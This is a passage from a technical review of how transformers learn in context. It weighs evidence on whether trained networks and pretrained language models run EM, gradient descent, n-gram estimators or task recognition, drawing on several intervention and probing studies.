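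Chen and colleagues then compared the transformer with EM and the spectral method in 2, 8, 32 and 128 dimensions, on 1,280 new problems for each number of components. With two components, all three methods had almost no error. As the number of components grew, EM became trapped in local maxima and did worse than the other two, which were about equally accurate. The transformer also beat EM on problems with more components than dimensions, which the spectral method cannot handle.

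EM's decline is to be expected, because its result depends on the starting point. Suppose that EM starts from randomly chosen data points and that the clusters are equally large. Each starting centre falls in a different cluster half the time when there are two clusters, but only 3.8 per cent of the time when there are five. EM can usually recover from a poor start with two clusters, but with more it may stay in a bad solution.

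### Why the existence proof does not explain this success

Chen and colleagues argue that their EM theorem supports the trained network's performance. However, the theorem describes a network that receives starting centres close to the true ones, and the trained network receives none. Plain EM gets stuck on many of these problems when it starts from poor centres. The trained network avoids these failures, so it must either compute a good starting point itself or use a different method, and the theorem covers neither.

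The construction does not always fit into the network, either. For up to five components, it needs 91 of the 128 available coordinates per token when the data has 32 dimensions, but 283, which is too many, when the data has 128. The three-layer clustering networks of He and colleagues were also too small for the construction meant to explain them.

Alternatively, the model could use a **learned initialisation**, in which the early layers compute approximate centres and the later layers refine them by EM. If the first four layers computed the starting centres, the other eight could run four iterations at two layers each. That would probably be enough, because in eight dimensions two random centres are typically more than 11 standard deviations apart.

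The network might instead use a spectral step to find the directions in which the centres lie. This would be consistent with its accuracy being similar to the spectral method's, but the standard spectral method fails with five components in two dimensions, where the network succeeds. The cubic tensor construction is also too large, because in 32 dimensions each token would have to store 1,024 tensor entries. A smaller calculation, based only on averages of products of two coordinates, could still give EM a starting point.

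In **amortised Bayesian estimation**, the network learns during training to map data directly to good estimates for the kind of problem it has seen. It learns this mapping once, whereas EM starts a new search for every data set. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that training gives the transformer information that EM lacks about the distribution of problems. This information can help it avoid the poor solutions where EM gets stuck, many of which place two fitted centres in the same cluster. In eight dimensions, two centres drawn from the training range lie within one standard deviation of each other only about four times in 100 million. A network that has learned this could reject such solutions.

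Chen and colleagues also changed the test problems and concluded that the network had learned an algorithm instead of overfitting to the training distribution. In eight dimensions, they added normal noise to the centres, with a standard deviation of up to 10 per coordinate. The largest setting raised the standard deviation of the centres' coordinates to 10.4, from 2.9 in training. The problems became harder, but the transformer still beat EM on mixtures of more than two components. Networks trained on smaller samples lost accuracy only gradually when tested on 128 points.

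These results make it unlikely that the network just memorised where centres tend to lie. But EM is easy to beat when it gets stuck, because a misplaced centre can be off by the whole distance between two clusters. Either a learned initialisation followed by EM or an amortised estimator that extrapolates reasonably well could produce these results.

### Four algorithms in one family of networks

Networks with the same architecture can learn different algorithms, depending on their training data. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers on sequences from Markov chains with ten states. A Markov chain has a table of transition probabilities, which gives the chance that each state follows the current one. The researchers used a fixed set of chains in each training run and varied the size of the set between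 runs. They found four algorithms, which differ in what they take from the prompt and how they use it.

| | Uses the frequency of each state | Uses the frequency of each transition |
|---|---|---|
| Generalises to new chains | Predicts states in proportion to how often they have occurred | Predicts what followed earlier occurrences of the current state |
| Relies on stored chains | Identifies the chain from its state frequencies, then uses its stored table | Identifies the chain from its transitions, then uses its stored table |

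All the networks began by predicting from state frequencies. Those trained on fewer than about 94 chains then memorised the chains, identifying them first by their states and later by their transitions. Those trained on more switched abruptly to counting transitions, which also works for chains they have never seen. Close to the boundary, the outcome depended on chance, and among 64 runs with 94 chains, some networks learned to count transitions early and others never did.

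A network that learns to count transitions may later stop doing so. When trained on between 94 and roughly 7,000 chains, networks generalised at first but drifted towards memorisation with further training. Gibson and colleagues estimate the upper threshold by extrapolation. Above it, the network apparently cannot store the chains well enough for memorisation to help.

The lower threshold depends on which mechanism the network learns first. When Gibson and colleagues slowed the learning of the attention required for transition counting, the threshold roughly doubled. When they gave the network the identity of the chain that generated each sequence, which speeds up memorisation, the threshold rose tenfold.

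This makes it risky to generalise from one trained network to another. Pathak and colleagues trained their networks on at most 30 rules, which the networks could memorise. Chen and colleagues trained theirs on 64 million problems with fresh centres, so the networks had to estimate the centres from each prompt. Although both groups studied mixtures, there is no reason to expect their networks to use the same algorithm.

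### Tests that can tell the candidates apart

Gibson and colleagues first compared the network's predictions with those of the four ideal predictors, on both training chains and new ones. This separates memorisation from generalisation but does not identify the mechanism, because two different mechanisms can give the same predictions. In a simplified model, they showed that the circuit used for memorising can also generalise if its internal vector is large enough (about 100 coordinates for ten states) and training includes enough chains.

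They then replaced the signal on one connection at a time with its average and measured how much the prediction changed, to find which connections mattered. In memorising networks, the second attention layer averages information about transitions into a single vector. Linear probes, which are simple decoders fitted to this vector, recovered the probability of each stored chain better than they recovered the transition statistics.

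Probing cannot show that the network uses the information a probe recovers, so Gibson and colleagues also took the vector from a sequence generated by one chain and inserted it into the forward pass for a sequence from another. The network then predicted according to the first chain's transition table, as expected if later layers use the vector to identify the chain.

The same methods could separate the explanations for the Gaussian-mixture networks, which so far rest on final estimates.

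| Test | Learned start, then EM | Spectral method | Amortised estimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode centres from successive layers | Later layers change the centres as EM would | The main directions of the data appear before the centres | The changes need not follow EM |
| Alter the decoded centres in a middle layer | Later layers continue EM from the altered centres | Later layers continue from the stored directions | The response need not follow EM |
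| Use more components than dimensions | Can succeed | The standard method fails | Can succeed if training included such problems |
| Move all the data far from the training range | EM still works if the start is good | Still works | Accuracy is likely to fall |

Changing the centres in a middle layer would be the most informative of these tests, because EM stays at a local maximum of the likelihood even when the centres are wrong. One could place two centres in the same cluster and a third between two other clusters, at a known local maximum. Layers that run EM would leave the centres there. If later layers moved them to the correct clusters, those layers would be computing something other than EM.

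## Whether large language models learn in context this way

The constructions and the small trained networks are often taken as evidence about large language models. The argument has three premises:

1. A transformer can run gradient descent, EM and similar algorithms in its forward pass.
2. Small transformers trained on regression problems appear to do something of the kind.
3. Language models are transformers too.

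All three premises are largely true, but they do not imply that language models learn in context by gradient descent or something like it.

### From a possible algorithm to an actual one

Transformers can be constructed to run gradient descent, Newton's iteration, ridge regression, EM and Bayesian model averaging. Showing that a transformer can run one of these algorithms is therefore no reason to prefer it to the others as an explanation of how large language models learn in context.

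Experiments on small networks narrow down which algorithm a network might be running, but only for networks trained the same way. Shen and colleagues point out that these networks were trained only on labelled examples, from the same family of functions as in the tests. Such a network can lower its loss only by getting better at predicting labels from examples. A language model learns to predict the next word of ordinary text, which is not made up of sequences of labelled examples. Gibson and colleagues found that networks with the same architecture learn different algorithms from different training data, so sharing an architecture with the small networks is weak evidence that a language model learns the same algorithm.

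Some researchers doubt the regression evidence itself. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) cites experiments in which transformers trained for least squares failed when the distribution of prompts shifted. This is evidence that the transformers were not computing exact least squares, but it is compatible with their taking a few gradient steps, because a step size stored in the weights suits only inputs like those seen in training.

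Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023) observe in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* that "gradient descent" also has two meanings in this debate. In the regression constructions, gradient descent trains a small model such as $w^\top x$, and the tokens carry that model's state. The bolder claim is that the prompt affects the language model as if gradient steps had fine-tuned its own weights, and the two claims need separate evidence.

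### Attention as an implicit weight update

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, made the case for the bolder claim. They start from a linear layer with weights $W_0$. Gradient descent adds a term $e_i x_i^\top$ for each training input $x_i$, where $e_i$ is the error signal times the negative learning rate. For a new input $q$, the trained layer outputs

$$\Big(W_0 + \sum_i e_i x_i^\top\Big) q = W_0\, q + \sum_i e_i\,(x_i^\top q).$$

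The last sum is linear attention, with the training inputs as keys and the error signals as values. Dai and colleagues then read the identity in reverse. They drop the softmax from an attention head and separate the tokens of the worked examples from the rest of the prompt, which gives

$$\Big(W_{\text{zero}} + \sum_i (W_V x_i)(W_K x_i)^\top\Big) q .$$

Here $x_i$ is a token from the examples, $q$ is the query vector, and $W_{\text{zero}}$ describes what the head does without examples. On this reading, the values $W_V x_i$ are "meta-gradients", and in-context learning is implicit fine-tuning.

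Dai and colleagues' algebra is correct, but it holds for every linear attention head, including one with random weights. In one dimension, an example token with key 2 and value 3 adds $6q$ to the output for a query $q$, as if a weight had risen by 6. For that rise to be a gradient step, the 3 would have to be an error signal for some loss, and the derivation does not specify one. In von Oswald and colleagues' regression construction, the values are residuals with their signs flipped, which gives the gradient of the squared error. Dai and colleagues also acknowledge that softmax attention may work in a more complex way.

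Evidence for the idea came from tests of two GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, on six text classification tasks. Each model received up to 32 examples, either in the prompt or as fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning changed only the key and value matrices and took one step per example, in the same order as in the prompt.

| Measure of similarity | 1.3 billion | 2.7 billion | For comparison |
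|---|---|---|---|
| Of the cases that fine-tuning corrected, share that the prompt also corrected | 85.6% | 89.4% | – |
| Cosine between the changes in attention outputs | 0.186 | 0.225 | About 0 for random changes |
| Cosine between attention scores within the query | 0.442 | 0.434 | 0.338 and 0.355 before fine-tuning |
| Rank correlation of attention to the examples | 0.193 | 0.214 | About 0 for random attention |

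The first measure is weak evidence on the sentiment task SST-2. There, the prompt corrected 91.8 per cent of the cases that fine-tuning had corrected in the smaller model. But the model got 92.7 per cent of all cases right with the prompt, so an unrelated method with the same accuracy would have overlapped about as much. On SST-5, a harder version with five labels, the overlap was 66.7 per cent, above the overall accuracy of 45.0 per cent. The two ways of learning also differed greatly in accuracy. On SST-2, fine-tuning raised the smaller model's accuracy from 70.5 to only 73.9 per cent, compared with 92.7 per cent for the prompt.

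Dai and colleagues then adapted momentum, a standard way to speed up gradient descent, by adding a running sum of past values to attention. In models with 350 million parameters, this raised average accuracy on six tasks from 51.9 to 54.7 per cent. The gain shows that the analogy can lead to useful designs, but the experiment does not test what ordinary attention computes. The change also makes attention favour recent tokens, which could improve accuracy for reasons unrelated to gradient descent.

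### Untrained models score about as well

Deutch and colleagues repeated the comparison on the smaller model and found a flaw in the measure for attention outputs. Dai and colleagues had scaled every output to length 1 before subtracting the output without examples. Because of the scaling, the subtraction leaves part of the output without examples behind, and this shared remainder makes unrelated changes look alike. Two independent random changes, each about 1.7 times as long as the output without examples, score 0.25, which is higher than either model's average. Without the scaling, the smaller model's average fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

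The original study compared the scores only with random vectors or with the model before fine-tuning. Deutch and colleagues added comparisons with networks that had never been trained and with networks that kept only their trained embeddings and layer normalisation. They also changed the measure for attention scores so that it compares changes in the scores rather than the scores themselves. The table shows their results averaged over five tasks.

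| Cosine between changes in | Trained model | Only embeddings and normalisation trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention outputs | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Attention scores | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

An untrained network has not acquired in-context learning, so its similarity to fine-tuning must come from the architecture or the measure. Similarity in attention outputs is therefore not evidence that trained models learn in context by gradient descent, though attention scores are still modestly more similar to fine-tuning in the trained model than in the untrained one.

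Deutch and colleagues also point to a structural obstacle, which they call layer causality. In a forward pass, what happens in layer 5 depends only on the layers below it. In fine-tuning, the update to layer 5 depends on an error signal passed back from the output through all the layers above. To match this, a forward pass would have to simulate backpropagation. Panigrahi and colleagues (2023) showed how a transformer could do this for a smaller transformer inside it, but Deutch and colleagues know of no evidence that real models do.

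Deutch and colleagues therefore tried a variant of gradient descent that respects the order of the layers. It turns each layer's output directly into a prediction of the next word, computes the loss of that prediction, and updates only that layer. Averaged over six tasks, the similarity rose from 0.102 to 0.167 for attention outputs and from 0.267 to 0.336 for changes in attention scores, but it was still low. The variant also makes much larger updates than ordinary fine-tuning, and they could not rule out that such side effects explain the gain.

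### The order of the examples

Shen and colleagues gave the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model one to eight examples in the prompt, or fine-tuned it on the same examples for 200 passes, and compared the ten most likely next tokens. Fine-tuning changed either the whole model or only the value matrix of a single layer, a guess at where a smaller internal model might be. On the news classification task AG News with four examples, prompting and fine-tuning agreed less than two prompts did when they gave the same examples in different orders.

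Fine-tuning on eight examples gave an accuracy of 42 per cent on AG News, and using 512 examples raised it only to 69 per cent. But 200 passes over eight examples can cause overfitting, as Shen and colleagues note, whereas a forward pass can carry out far fewer steps. They also could not search every part of the model that might act as the smaller model. Their results are evidence against the idea that prompting resembles fine-tuning to convergence, but much weaker evidence on whether prompting resembles gradient descent on a small model stored in the tokens.

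LLaMA's output probabilities also varied considerably across ten orders of the same eight examples, which rules out exact full-batch gradient descent. Deutch and colleagues reply that gradient descent also depends on order if it takes the examples one at a time, as in the fine-tuning of Dai and colleagues. This answers the argument in principle, but Shen and colleagues also tested stochastic gradient descent and Adam, which both depend on order, and found LLaMA more sensitive to order than either.

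A gap of that size is still compatible with some sequential methods. Online gradient descent with a constant step size can be very sensitive to the order of the examples, as in the causal regression network that Ding and colleagues analysed.

### Candidate algorithms for hidden Markov models

*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) compares pretrained models with several algorithms. (Its first author is Yijia Dai, not Damai Dai, who led the 2022 study.) The task is to continue a sequence generated by a hidden Markov model. In such a model, an unseen state changes at random from step to step, and each step produces a visible symbol with probabilities that depend on the state. The study tests EM directly through the Baum–Welch algorithm, which is EM for hidden Markov models.

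| Candidate | How it predicts the next symbol |
|---|---|
| Linear n-gram | Adds a contribution from each of the last $n$ symbols, with weights fitted to the sequence by gradient steps or ridge regression |
| Non-linear n-gram | Treats each combination of the last $n$ symbols as a separate case and tallies what followed it, or does the equivalent with a kernel |
| Spectral | Tracks the hidden state with matrices built from the frequencies of single symbols, pairs and triples |
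| Baum–Welch | Estimates all the probabilities by EM, given the number of hidden states |

Yijia Dai and colleagues ran 12 open models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo families, without any fine-tuning. They used 75 different processes, most of the comparisons having four hidden states, and sequences of up to 4,096 symbols. To measure fit, they compared the model's probabilities $p_k$ for the next symbol with a candidate's probabilities $q_k$ by the Hellinger distance,

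$$\sqrt{1 - \sum_k \sqrt{p_k q_k}},$$

which is 0 for identical predictions and 1 for predictions with no symbol in common.

As the sequences grew longer, the language models' predictions generally approached the best possible ones, which are those made knowing the true probabilities. No candidate matched the language models on every process at every length. The study rules out Baum–Welch with confidence, because Baum–Welch predicts well after only a few symbols, while the language models improve gradually.

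That verdict applies to EM under favourable conditions. The researchers gave Baum–Welch the correct number of hidden states, ten random restarts and up to 200 iterations per start. Qwen3-1.7B, the model they examined most closely, has 28 layers, so it could run at most 14 iterations if each took two layers, as in the Gaussian-mixture construction. The E-step is also harder here because each hidden state depends on the one before. The candidates did not include EM stopped after a few iterations.

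### Changing what the model has computed

Yijia Dai and colleagues also examined the internal states of Qwen3-1.7B. They reduced the token states in each layer to the few directions in which the states vary most, and fitted a linear decoder for a quantity that a candidate computes. Then they took two sequences with different values of that quantity. While the model processed the first sequence, they changed its last token state just enough that the decoder returned the second sequence's value. If the model uses that quantity, its prediction should change accordingly.

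The tests covered two kinds of process. In the first, the hidden state changes slowly and the symbols are noisy, so a good prediction must combine many observations. In the second, the latest symbol is nearly enough to identify the hidden state. A bigram prediction, which depends only on the latest symbol, was easy to decode in both. Changing it steered the model in the second kind of process but had almost no effect in the first. Changing the linear n-gram prediction, with $n = 4$, steered the model in both, and in the first kind it had a clearly stronger effect than changing the spectral candidate.

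The n-gram predictors did best. On the noisy process, the model performed as well as the linear n-gram after about 64 symbols, while the bigram and spectral methods still performed worse after 4,096 symbols.

The study describes the models as learning "finite-window, gradient-descent-like approximations". The evidence is stronger for the finite window than for gradient descent. The researchers computed the n-gram weights for the decoding and the interventions by ridge regression, solved in closed form at each position. Of the fitted versions, ridge regression and gradient steps on the cross-entropy loss both reached the language models' performance, but gradient steps on the squared error did not. The experiment does not show that the layers improve the weights step by step.

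The successful interventions also changed a prediction, not the weights that produced it, so a patch could work by overwriting the answer the model was about to give. This cannot explain all the results, because changing a bigram prediction, which is the same kind of quantity, did little on the noisy process.

Even so, the experiments could have counted against any of the linear, non-linear and spectral candidates, whereas the study's existence proofs show only that transformers can implement them. The experiments also test whether information that can be decoded from the model affects its prediction. On the noisy process, the decoder recovered the probabilities of the hidden states well in the first three layers, but replacing the last token's whole state in those layers did not steer the prediction. In OLMo-2-1B, such replacements failed throughout, although the probabilities were again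 easy to decode.

### Two behavioural tests from 2026

Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, tested numerical regression in Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. They drew functions from Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions of a chosen smoothness, and gave the models up to 49 input–output pairs as text. With more examples, the models' errors approached those of Gaussian-process regression, the optimal method when the smoothness is known. These errors stayed well below the error expected from simply repeating the output of the nearest input.

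This makes simple copying unlikely but does not identify an algorithm. Gaussian-process regression has a closed-form solution, and gradient descent on the corresponding penalised regression problem converges to the same predictions, so the two methods cannot be distinguished from an error curve.

Narnoli and Surdeanu (2026), in *The Alchemy of Thought*, compared GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-7B with conventional classifiers on six text classification tasks. The language models and the classifiers received the same examples, chosen for their similarity to the test case. The language models agreed slightly more often with a nearest-neighbour classifier than with logistic regression. Narnoli and Surdeanu take this as evidence that attention resembles nearest neighbours more than gradient descent.

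The contrast is not a sharp one, because a single gradient step for least squares from $w = 0$ already predicts with a sum of the examples' labels, weighted by each example's similarity to the query. Logistic regression fitted to the examples corresponds to many steps of gradient descent rather than one. The classifiers also used text embeddings from a separate model, so they measured similarity differently from the language models.

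### Recognising a task or copying an answer

Xie and colleagues (2021) explain in-context learning as implicit Bayesian inference. As Shen and colleagues summarise it, pretraining teaches a model many latent tasks, and the examples in a prompt indicate which one applies. Olsson and colleagues (2022) instead emphasise copying. They describe induction heads, which are attention heads that use similar patterns earlier in the text to predict what comes next.

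| Change to the prompt | Iterative estimator fitted to the examples | Recognition of a known task | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | The examples stop helping | The examples can still help through their inputs and format | Repeats random labels |
| A query far from the examples | Extends the fitted rule | Applies the known rule | Repeats a label already seen |
| A rule unlike any in pretraining | Can learn it | Chooses the closest known task | Works only where patterns recur |

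The effect of random labels is evidence for task recognition, at least in familiar language tasks. Akata and colleagues note that Min and colleagues (2022) found that examples still improved performance when their labels were random. An estimator fitted to random labels would learn nothing useful. Narnoli and Surdeanu's accuracy figures fit the same explanation. On SST-2 with ten examples, GPT-4o-mini reached 92 per cent and the two conventional classifiers reached 72 and 73 per cent, so most of its advantage must come from what it had already learned about sentiment.

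Models' performance on artificial sequences and functions is harder to explain as recognition of a specific task, because each prompt has its own random function or sequence. In these cases the models do extract a rule from the examples. Narnoli and Surdeanu describe work by Zhou and colleagues (2025), who found that rare examples influence language models more than common ones and inferred that the models learn from prediction errors. But Bayesian inference also shifts further on surprising evidence, so the result is consistent with either explanation.

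In some cases, more than one account can be true. For linear regression with normally distributed weights and noise, the Bayesian answer is ridge regression, and gradient descent on the penalised loss is one way to approach that answer step by step. Similarly, the non-linear n-gram tally is a form of copying, since it looks up earlier occurrences of the recent symbols and counts what followed.

Hendel and colleagues (2023) and Todd and colleagues (2023) propose that a model compresses the examples into a single "task vector" that steers it to perform the task. Deutch and colleagues list this view among the alternatives to gradient descent, but a regression network that stores its weights $w$ in the last token also compresses the examples into a vector. Under either account, moving the vector into another prompt would transfer the task. To distinguish the two accounts, one would have to follow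 the vector through the layers and check whether each change reduces the error on the examples, as an iterative estimator requires.
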